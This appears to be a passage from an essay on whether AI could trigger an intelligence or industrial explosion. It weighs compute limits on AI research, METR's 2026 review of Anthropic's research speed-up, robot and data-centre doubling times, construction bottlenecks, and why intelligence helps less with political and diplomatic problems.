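AI researchers test ideas by changing a program or its training data, training a model, and measuring whether it has improved. They don't have to wait for cells to divide or patients to grow old, but they do need computing power, usually called compute, which comes from large numbers of specialised chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments.

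AI research matters more to the intelligence explosion than any other field because a better AI is also a better researcher. It could find the next improvement sooner, and a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. If AI research is limited by thinking, progress could speed up enormously inside a few data centres, without a new laboratory or collider. But if it is limited by experiments, as Kelly suggested in 2017, most of the extra researchers would spend their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

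Copies of an AI researcher also need chips to run on, and a chip running one can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### A thousand times the researchers

Suppose a company had a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights on the two, the formula used earlier for thinking and physical work gives these results:

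| Elasticity | Research output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.6 | About 330 times |

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which is how easily one can replace the other. They collected figures on staff, pay and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded to prices. If companies use far more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, compute can probably replace some of the researchers' work. If the amount of compute per researcher hardly changes, companies probably need both.

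Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research, depending on how they measured compute. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6 when they counted all research compute, which would make the two good substitutes, but about zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest models of the day.

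An invented example shows how the same facts can produce both answers. Suppose researchers' pay quadruples relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 16 times as much compute per researcher. Sixteen is four squared, so the elasticity is 2. But if the largest models have also become 16 times as big, a full-size experiment now costs four times as much relative to pay, and companies still run the same number per researcher. That implies an elasticity of zero.

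So the answer depends on whether AI research needs full-size experiments, and spending data can't show that. The data also cover only four companies, and nearly everything about them was growing at once. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much labour or twice as much compute.

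### Getting more from each chip

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has argued that a shortage of compute would not soon stop an intelligence explosion. Researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones. With plenty of AI labour, they could also plan each experiment more carefully and abandon unpromising ones sooner, much as Anissimov suggested for laboratories. They could also write more efficient code to get more out of the same chips.

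These savings can accumulate, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, chips that can train one such model today could train three in the same time a year from now, and 81 in four years. Recent progress also gives Davidson some support. *METR Time Horizons* argues that AI improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and that this training used only a fraction of the companies' training compute.

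Some savings have a limit, though. If a program already uses chips at 50% of their capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Other improvements can only be fully appreciated at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 estimate by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that better methods for pretraining, the first stage of training, had raised efficiency 2.5 times a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to a nearly hundredfold gain for large models and a less than eightfold gain for small ones. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore have discarded some of the best ideas.

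Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only as far as there is compute to use them. AI would then stop improving without more chips, however clever its researchers were. But they also offer another explanation for Gundlach's result, which is that companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. A company that couldn't get more chips would look for other kinds of improvement, and nobody knows how many it would find.

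### When would progress keep accelerating?

Cunningham and colleagues built a model to work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In the model, better AI adds to research effort, which produces more efficient training methods, which in turn produce better AI. Each link has a strength, which is roughly the percentage increase in its output when its input rises by 1%. Progress keeps speeding up if the three strengths multiplied together come to more than 1, and gradually slows down if they come to less than 1.

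Two of the strengths can be estimated from past data. Research inputs and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year, so the link between them has a strength of about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that the link from efficiency to ability has a strength of 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The remaining link, from better AI to more research effort, therefore needs a strength of at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that strength, each extra point on the index makes research about 15% more productive.

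Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain in productivity at about 9% for each point that a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear advantage. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken at least a ninefold gain. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that the return to better AI is rising and could cross the threshold soon.

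Better data could easily change this conclusion. Some estimates put the improvement in training methods at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI has already passed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overstated their fourfold gain, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

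More chips would also help AI research, and companies can buy them with the revenue from better AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026. But chip production limits how fast such purchases can speed up research.

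### What the companies reported in 2026

Published figures for Anthropic range from less than twofold to twelvefold, largely because they measure different things.

| 2026 | What the figure measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| April | Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain | 4 |
| April to June | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| August | Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up | Less than 2 |
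| September | Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up | At least 1.5 |
| October | Staff's own estimate, using the best internal model | 12 |
| November | METR's estimate of the rise in the pace of model improvement | 1.9 |

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial by METR (2026), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a later trial, returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough that AI may not have helped at all. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the trial missed some of the programmers and tasks that AI helps most.

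Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that an eightfold increase in code implied that researchers had become at least twice as productive. If coding used to take half their time and the new code is as good as the old, one standard formula puts the productivity gain at 2.8 times, the square root of eight. Kwa said others at METR disagreed. One reader objected that his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones only about as often as before. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern on GitHub.

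Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed-up were lower. In May METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and badly framed. In its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September the company still found no sustained doubling of its pace. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks.

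### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the results of an investigation it had carried out inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This was higher than the 1.7 in an earlier system card because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released.

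METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people rather than by working alone. On a simple reading of these figures, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had no help from AI, instead of 1.9 times.

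METR, which had Anthropic's compute figures for many kinds of training, says it is confident that faster growth in the company's training compute did not cause the acceleration. But companies were still adding chips quickly throughout the period, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3 times a year. The investigation therefore shows that AI can speed up research while compute keeps growing, but not how long the faster pace would last if that growth stopped.

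METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or new methods that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the roughly 100-page report, took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi says this included the analysis of bottlenecks.

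Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He admitted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are believable, but the company is a poor judge of how much secrecy is necessary. METR did publish one conclusion unfavourable to Anthropic, that the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

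The twelvefold figure in the table came from informal polls on the company's Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort, and a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

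The figure of 1.9 has weaknesses too. It comes from tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. And some of the acceleration may have causes other than AI's help with research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025.

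### Is AI research like mathematics?

In a September post on Noahpinion, the writer Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. He cited OpenAI data showing that AI was automating only short pieces of research, and he saw no sign that progress had sped up. He also expected each improvement in AI to speed up research by less than the one before, and further progress to need exponentially more compute and money.

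The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at research spending and found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. Their model suggests that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

METR's report weakens Naam's claim that progress had not sped up, at least at Anthropic. Zvi says that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. The report does much less to weaken Garicano and Imas's argument, because a company can improve its models twice as fast and still pay more for each improvement.

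By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress at AI research as it has at mathematics. He says both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. In both, a computer can also check the answers, so an AI can practise thousands of times. In every such field, he says, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

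The comparison fits some parts of AI research. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs faster, and Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. But checking a new design for a large model may require training a large model, which takes far more computing power than checking a proof. A researcher who does 50 times as much work will want to run many more experiments, and if they are large, the company will soon run out of chips. Patel's forecast therefore depends on Davidson being right that small experiments are usually enough.

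### Practice on real problems

Even if AI research speeds up enormously, the resulting AI may be much better at some things than others. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research will not quickly produce an AI that is good at everything, because AI systems get good at what they can practise, and companies have little for them to practise on outside programming and similar fields. The internet is full of working code, but an article about negotiation does not record how to negotiate. Reed also doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Where there are no data, even a method that learns ten times as much from a given dataset would not help.

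Reed doubts that simulation can replace real results, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task without them. He points out that programmers would have rejected almost half of the code that automatic graders accepted on one well-known test. Some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company can't be sure whether customers will buy a product until it goes on sale.

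An AI that could learn a new job as quickly as a person does might not need practice beforehand. Reed replies that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to develop such an AI, but this is the least convincing part of his argument. Researchers could test a learning method on thousands of unfamiliar games, programs and puzzles inside a data centre. People also learned to manage companies, even though human learning evolved before companies existed.

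A fast learner would still have to wait for results. If it takes a year to find out whether a business strategy worked, copies of the learner managing a thousand companies could compare a thousand strategies, but only at the end of the year, and only if the companies agreed to share what they had learned.

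## Building data centres, factories and robots

A shortage of chips can delay AI research, and a shortage of robots can delay laboratory work. People manufacture both today, but machines might one day do so without them. If each new machine could help build more machines, the equipment whose scarcity Kelly emphasised would multiply. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this an industrial explosion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. One advantage of this reply to Kelly is that it accepts his main point that thinking alone cannot build anything.

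Factories have made machines for two centuries without any such explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that labour limited growth, because every extra machine needed people to run it. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, this limit would disappear.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect the process to begin with AI directing human workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them and reorganise whole factories. They guess that this would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. They also think the manual workforce could double as office workers lost their jobs to AI. Together, these gains would multiply physical output about tenfold.

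That estimate is probably too high. Some firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Producing ten times as much would also take far more steel and electricity, which can't be obtained just by giving workers advice.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories could make every part it needs, so no robot would have to copy itself. The important number is then the doubling time, which is how long the network takes to build as much equipment as it already has.

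| Estimate | Grounds | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, from factories | What US factories produce each year, compared with the value of their equipment | About 1 year |
| Davidson and Hadshar, from robots | How soon a robot could pay for another robot and its share of a new factory | About 1 year |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, from robots | How soon a robot could pay for another robot | Under 6 months |
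| MacAskill and Moorhouse, from factories | Two years to build a factory, with three-quarters of factories building more | 2.5 years |

The first estimate starts from US manufacturing in 2022, which added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made nothing but more factories would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

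For the second estimate, they suppose that a robot does the job of a labourer earning $40,000 a year. Working day and night triples its output, and it works twice as well as an average person, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year. A robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner may spread that cost over ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and that part of the price would rise tenfold. Allowing for this, and for savings on human designers and managers, brings the estimate back to about a year.

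The payback calculations also assume that manual work keeps its present price. The first robots might earn $240,000 a year, but competition among a billion of them would push that figure down. The factory estimate is better because it relies less on wages, and Davidson and Hadshar give it more weight. But it leaves out mines, power stations and other equipment outside manufacturing, and they acknowledge that a shortage of some other kind of capital could slow everything down. They also summarise their results inconsistently, as "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix.

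In the final stage, machines become microscopic and copy themselves much faster, as small organisms do. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. The comparison shows that physical things can copy themselves that quickly, but not that anyone can design machines that do so and can also build power stations.

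### What a doubling time implies

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 145,000 times |
| 1 year | 1,024 times |
| 2.5 years | 16 times |
| 5 years | 4 times |
| 8 years | 2.4 times |

Even with a one-year doubling time, the amount of equipment would only double in the first year, and Kelly would be right that little happens in the first week. But it would grow about a thousandfold within a decade, which would still be cause for concern. With a five-year doubling time, it would grow fourfold in a decade, which is closer to a strong industrial boom.

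The doubling time might also shrink as robots got cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that if robots improved as the wider economy has, the growth rate of the robot population would double after every three doublings in number. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total, and the three after that nine months. An endless series of such doublings would take only six years, at which point the number of robots would be infinite, so something would stop the growth before then. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is a good reason not to trust such extrapolations very far.

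Physics limits how large industry can grow, but the limit is high. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could raise world energy use a hundredfold. If industry doubled in size every year, it would need that much energy in less than seven years.

### How long one data centre took

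Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track the construction of a data centre outside Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Its power figures cover the computers but not their cooling.

| Date | Progress | Power for computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Approval for a cryptocurrency campus | 0 |
| 2022 | 200-megawatt substation | 0 |
| May 2024 | Land clearing for the first two buildings | 0 |
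| September 2025 | Building 1 running | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | Building 2 running | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 running | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 running | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 running (estimated) | 824 MW |

The first building took 16 months from land clearing to operation, and all eight took about 29 months, at an estimated cost of $31.2 billion. The whole project took about five years from its earlier approval, which Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe confirms plans for 200MW AI data center in Texas* reports. The developer, Crusoe, had already designed the first phase when it announced the project in July 2024, so instant design would have saved little time after that. In March 2025, Crusoe expected to finish the last six buildings in mid-2026 (Crusoe, 2025), which makes them a few months late.

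Elon Musk's company xAI built in six months what had taken 15 months at Abilene, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*. Part of the time saved came from the choice of regulator. For power, xAI bought an old power station just across the state line from Memphis, in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Environmental and civil rights groups took legal action over the company's use of unpermitted turbines.

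The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. People built these data centres, and capacity still grew faster than the one-year doubling Davidson and Hadshar propose for robots.

### What held up construction in 2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that spending by five technology companies, mostly on data centres, now exceeds world investment in oil and gas production. Yet *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) forecasts about as much electricity demand from data centres in 2030 as the IEA had forecast a year earlier, because shortages of equipment and grid connections offset the faster growth in demand.

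| What developers wait for | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 5 to 7 years |
| 100-megawatt grid connection in Northern Virginia | 7 years |
| New transmission line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| High-end memory chips | 1 to 2 years |

The waits for transformers and memory come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's findings, and the upper figure for turbines comes from BIC Magazine's *Navigating the $150B power boom and reality gap*. Memory should be the easiest shortage to end. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that new factories should ease the shortage of chips and memory by late 2027 or early 2028, but a lack of power could halt new construction by 2030.

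The laws of physics don't require any of these waits. The five-year wait for a turbine comes from limited investment, not from the time it takes to make one. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders of turbines for data centres rose 70% in 2025, but manufacturers are cautious about adding capacity because they could be left with idle factories if the boom ended. A better forecast of demand might help a little, but customers would help more by paying in advance, as the US government did for Moderna's vaccine.

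Developers are avoiding the queue for turbines by generating power with engines taken from retired aircraft and converted to burn natural gas. An analyst quoted in UA.News' *US data centers deploy aircraft engines amid power delays* says this can get a data centre running in about two years. The engines are less efficient and more polluting than ordinary power-station turbines, so experts see them mainly as a stopgap.

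Other projects stopped because regulators or residents opposed them. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres. More intelligence might produce a quieter or cleaner design, but residents could still reject it.

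Some of the data centres that don't get built were never real projects, so these limits don't explain the whole shortfall. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that US developers have asked for 1,066 gigawatts of grid connections, equal to 83% of the country's large-scale generating capacity. Many developers file the same project with several utilities, and some are speculators. When the utility company Exelon began demanding financial commitments, its high-probability data-centre demand fell from 18 gigawatts to 11. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs predicted only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would come online. Speculative plans may account for some of the rest.

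MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to overcome legal limits, since a country that waived its permit requirements and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. If a country with a tenth of the world's industrial capacity doubled it every year while other countries' capacity stayed the same, it would overtake all of them combined in just over three years. But it could only do this if it didn't depend on equipment from slower countries, and the most advanced chips come from a supply chain that no country controls alone.

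### Chip factories and robots

Chip factories take longer to build than data centres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and began volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its first factory in Japan, which makes older and simpler chips, took about two years and eight months. Even a finished factory takes months to turn a blank silicon wafer into advanced chips.

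Capacity can double quickly even if each factory takes years to build, because companies can build several at once, but they have to start early. If demand for chips doubled every year and a factory took three years to build, companies would have to start enough factories now to meet eight times today's demand. For turbines with a five-year wait, the multiple would be 32. Few boards would approve that much construction based on a forecast, even if the forecaster were highly intelligent.

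Robots are much further behind. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. Most of these robots repeat a narrow set of movements, and people still install and repair them. Industry estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider production of a billion humanoids a year, about 100,000 times the output they assumed for early 2025. Reaching that would take nearly 17 years if output doubled every year. However, a billion humanoids would weigh about as much as the cars the world already makes each year, so converting car factories could save many of those years.

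Control is a harder problem than weight. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 research competition with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning program scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Newer programs may do much better, and better AI should help directly, because robots of the same type can share what they learn. But the internet has far less data on handling objects than on writing code. Noahpinion noted in 2026 that AI had threatened the work of mathematicians before that of truck drivers, and that long-distance trucking employed slightly more Americans than a decade earlier.

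### Wear, supply chains and the lesson of the war

Machines also wear out. A robot that lasts 10,000 working hours would run for almost five years at 40 hours a week, but for less than 14 months if it worked day and night. If each robot took a year to build another, it would make little more than one replacement before breaking down. Ordinary industrial robots last much longer, and a repair costs less than a new machine, so the real problem should be milder. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow $25,000 a year for upkeep and running costs on a $100,000 robot. Nobody has run large numbers of humanoids around the clock for long enough to check that figure.

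Supply chains are a more serious objection because one missing part can stop a factory. Transformers need a special steel that only one major American company makes, and imports meet about 80% of US demand, according to BIC Magazine. The most advanced chips need Zeiss's mirrors, which depend on skills nobody has written down. Robots that could copy everything except the mirrors could not double the supply of those chips.

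The usual reply is that factories can change very quickly when a government insists. The Second World War, which Anissimov used as an example of faster research, is a better example of faster production. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941, and by 1944 the factory was producing about one bomber an hour. The first Liberty cargo ship took 244 days to build, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks.

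These figures show that ordinary human intelligence, given money and authority, can enormously speed up slow supply chains. But total American industrial output only about doubled between 1940 and 1944. Aircraft production could grow so much faster because the government stopped civilian car production and moved its factories, metal and workers to the war effort. Data centres have grown in a similar way, by outbidding other industries for turbines and electricians. An industrial explosion could not rely on taking equipment from other industries, because it would have to double the mines, power stations and machine-tool factories as well.

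## Diplomacy and public decisions: when other people must agree

Better robots could build a data centre faster, but they could not make Lordstown allow one. Many of the things people most want from governments, such as peace, affordable homes and good schools, also depend on other people agreeing. As in medicine, the facts behind these decisions may be incomplete and the results slow.

### Tame and wicked problems

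In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued that scientific methods work badly on social policy. They called the problems of mathematicians, chemists and chess players "tame" because the solver has a clear task and can tell when it is finished. They called public policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and listed ten properties of such problems. The table applies their list to a chess puzzle and to high rents in a city.

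| Property of a wicked problem | Chess puzzle | High rents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can state it definitively | The position and rules state it | Too few homes, or wages too low? |
| It has no stopping point | Checkmate | Money or patience runs out |
| Answers are better or worse, not true or false | Right or wrong | Owners and tenants judge differently |
| No immediate or final test exists | Seconds | Effects spread over decades |
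| Every attempt has lasting effects | Players can start again | A tower may stand for a century |
| Nobody can list all the possible answers | The rules limit the moves | New policies are always possible |
| Each case is unique | Positions recur | Cities differ |
| It is a symptom of another problem | It stands alone | Poor transport may be to blame |
| The chosen explanation determines the remedy | Not applicable | Blaming landlords suggests rent control |
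| The planner has no right to be wrong | A mistake harms nobody | Residents live with mistakes |

The list describes rents well, but it doesn't divide problems as neatly as the two labels suggest. Mathematicians looking for ever larger networks have no natural place to stop, and a doctor can't take back a wrong dose. Some public problems are also tamer than the list implies. A council can raise parking charges in one district, watch what happens, and lower them again. Differences between cities don't rule out learning from such experiments, since doctors learn from trials even though no two patients are the same.

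Wickedness is therefore a matter of degree, and intelligence helps more with some of the ten properties than with others. A more intelligent adviser could suggest new remedies, trace causes through more steps, and find useful precedents in other cities, but it couldn't make the effects of a new building appear sooner. And if owners want prices to rise while tenants want them to fall, better analysis can't show which group is right, because they may already agree on the facts.

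### Why the moon was easier

Shortly before Apollo 11 launched in July 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor families to the launch site to protest the cost. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* recounts how Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, told them that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play." He said he would call off the launch if that would solve their problems.

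In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the moon could not fix its poorest city districts. Progress was still very uneven when he returned to the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011). Medicine could prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, he wrote, but methods of educating children had hardly improved.

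Apollo had a single goal, and engineers could test each part before the flight. Congress had to pay for it, but the moon had no residents who could object. The districts Nelson had in mind and the suburbs around them were full of people with their own aims.

Some poverty has been much easier to reduce than Paine suggested. About 35% of Americans aged 65 and over were poor in 1959, compared with roughly 10% in recent decades. Larger public pensions caused most of the decline, and they required votes in Congress but no new science. This supports Nelson's view that technology was not the main obstacle, though it also shows that the main obstacle could be overcome.

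In *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008), Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz proposed three rules for predicting where technology would help. A good fix contains most of what causes the desired effect, people can agree on whether it worked, and research improves a standard method that already exists. They contrasted vaccinating children with teaching them to read. A vaccine acts in much the same way whoever gives the injection, but a reading lesson depends on the teacher, the pupil and the pupil's home, and experts disagree about the best method.

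AI might make teaching more like vaccination, because an AI tutor could give millions of children equally good lessons. In a 2024 trial in Nigeria, pupils who used GPT-4 in an after-school programme for six weeks scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than a comparison group, which is a large gain for such a short time. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra study time.

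Vaccination also needs more consent than the contrast suggests. If one person with measles would infect 15 others in a population without immunity, about 93% of people must be immune to stop its spread (1 − 1/15). If a tenth of parents refuse the vaccine, a better one helps little unless those parents accept it.

### When an invention makes agreement easier

*The hard problems for superintelligence*, a short essay, lists four kinds of problem that even very advanced AI might barely affect: coordinating countries, changing habits, changing values, and getting people to give up privileges. Its examples include action on climate change, where each country would like the others to bear the cost. Nelson, however, calls global warming a prime example of a problem that needs new technology.

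Both descriptions can be right, because technology changes how much agreement a problem requires. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings it only 3 in benefits, with the rest going to its neighbours. The country has no selfish reason to act without a treaty. If someone invents a way to make the same cut for 2, the country gains by acting alone. Solar panels have become about 90% cheaper since 2010, and many countries now install them mainly to save money. An AI that designed a much better battery might therefore do more for the climate than one that drafted a better treaty, although people would still have to manufacture the battery.

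It is harder to see what anyone could invent to settle a dispute over a holy site.

### Why rational governments fail to agree

War harms both sides, and they could avoid that harm by agreeing beforehand on whatever division the fighting would lead to. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops sensible leaders from doing so.

Suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 50 to A (60 − 10) and 30 to B (40 − 10). Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70. In general, if the prize counts as 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and war would cost A *a* and B *b*, the bargaining range for A's share runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, so it widens as the costs of war rise.

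Now suppose A puts its own chance at 80%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A wants at least 70 and B will give up at most 60, so they can't agree. With these costs, a deal becomes impossible once their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Leaders may disagree because they are biased, or because a war is so complicated that their analysts reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Better AI could help with both. But Fearon is more interested in disagreements that arise because each side knows things the other doesn't.

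Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far their own army had improved. If they had announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, because a weak Japan would have said the same thing.

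Governments can also ignore a true warning. On 18 July 1914 the German official Gottlieb von Jagow predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A more perceptive analyst might have taken the warning seriously, but would still have had to tell it apart from a bluff.

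Uncertainty can make war likely even if both sides agree on the odds of winning and calculate perfectly. Keep A's chance at 60%, but suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 35, and considers the two equally likely. B would accept a demand for 70 in either case. If A demands 95, B accepts only if war would cost it 35, and otherwise fights a war worth 50 to A. Demanding 95 brings A an average of 72.5, so it is the better choice despite a 50% risk of war. Greater intelligence would help A only if it revealed B's costs.

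B could try to reveal its costs itself, but it would claim they were low whether or not that was true. To convince A, B has to do something that a less determined country would avoid, such as mobilising its army. That can inform A but also make war more likely.

Even if both governments forecast everything correctly, they might also fight because one can't rely on the other's promises. Suppose A has a 40% chance of winning now but will have an 80% chance next year, and that most of the prize's value lies in later years. B can get 50 by fighting now (60 − 10). If B waits, A can demand up to 90 and leave B with 10. Both would do better if A promised never to use its new strength and B could rely on that promise, but A would have a reason to break it, so B might attack now.

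An inventive negotiator can help when a dispute is over something that seems impossible to divide. Fearon points out that the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He thinks domestic politics, rather than the nature of the thing in dispute, usually prevents such compromises. His model also leaves out leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer from it, though he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. They may reject a settlement that would benefit both countries.

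### How much better can forecasts get?

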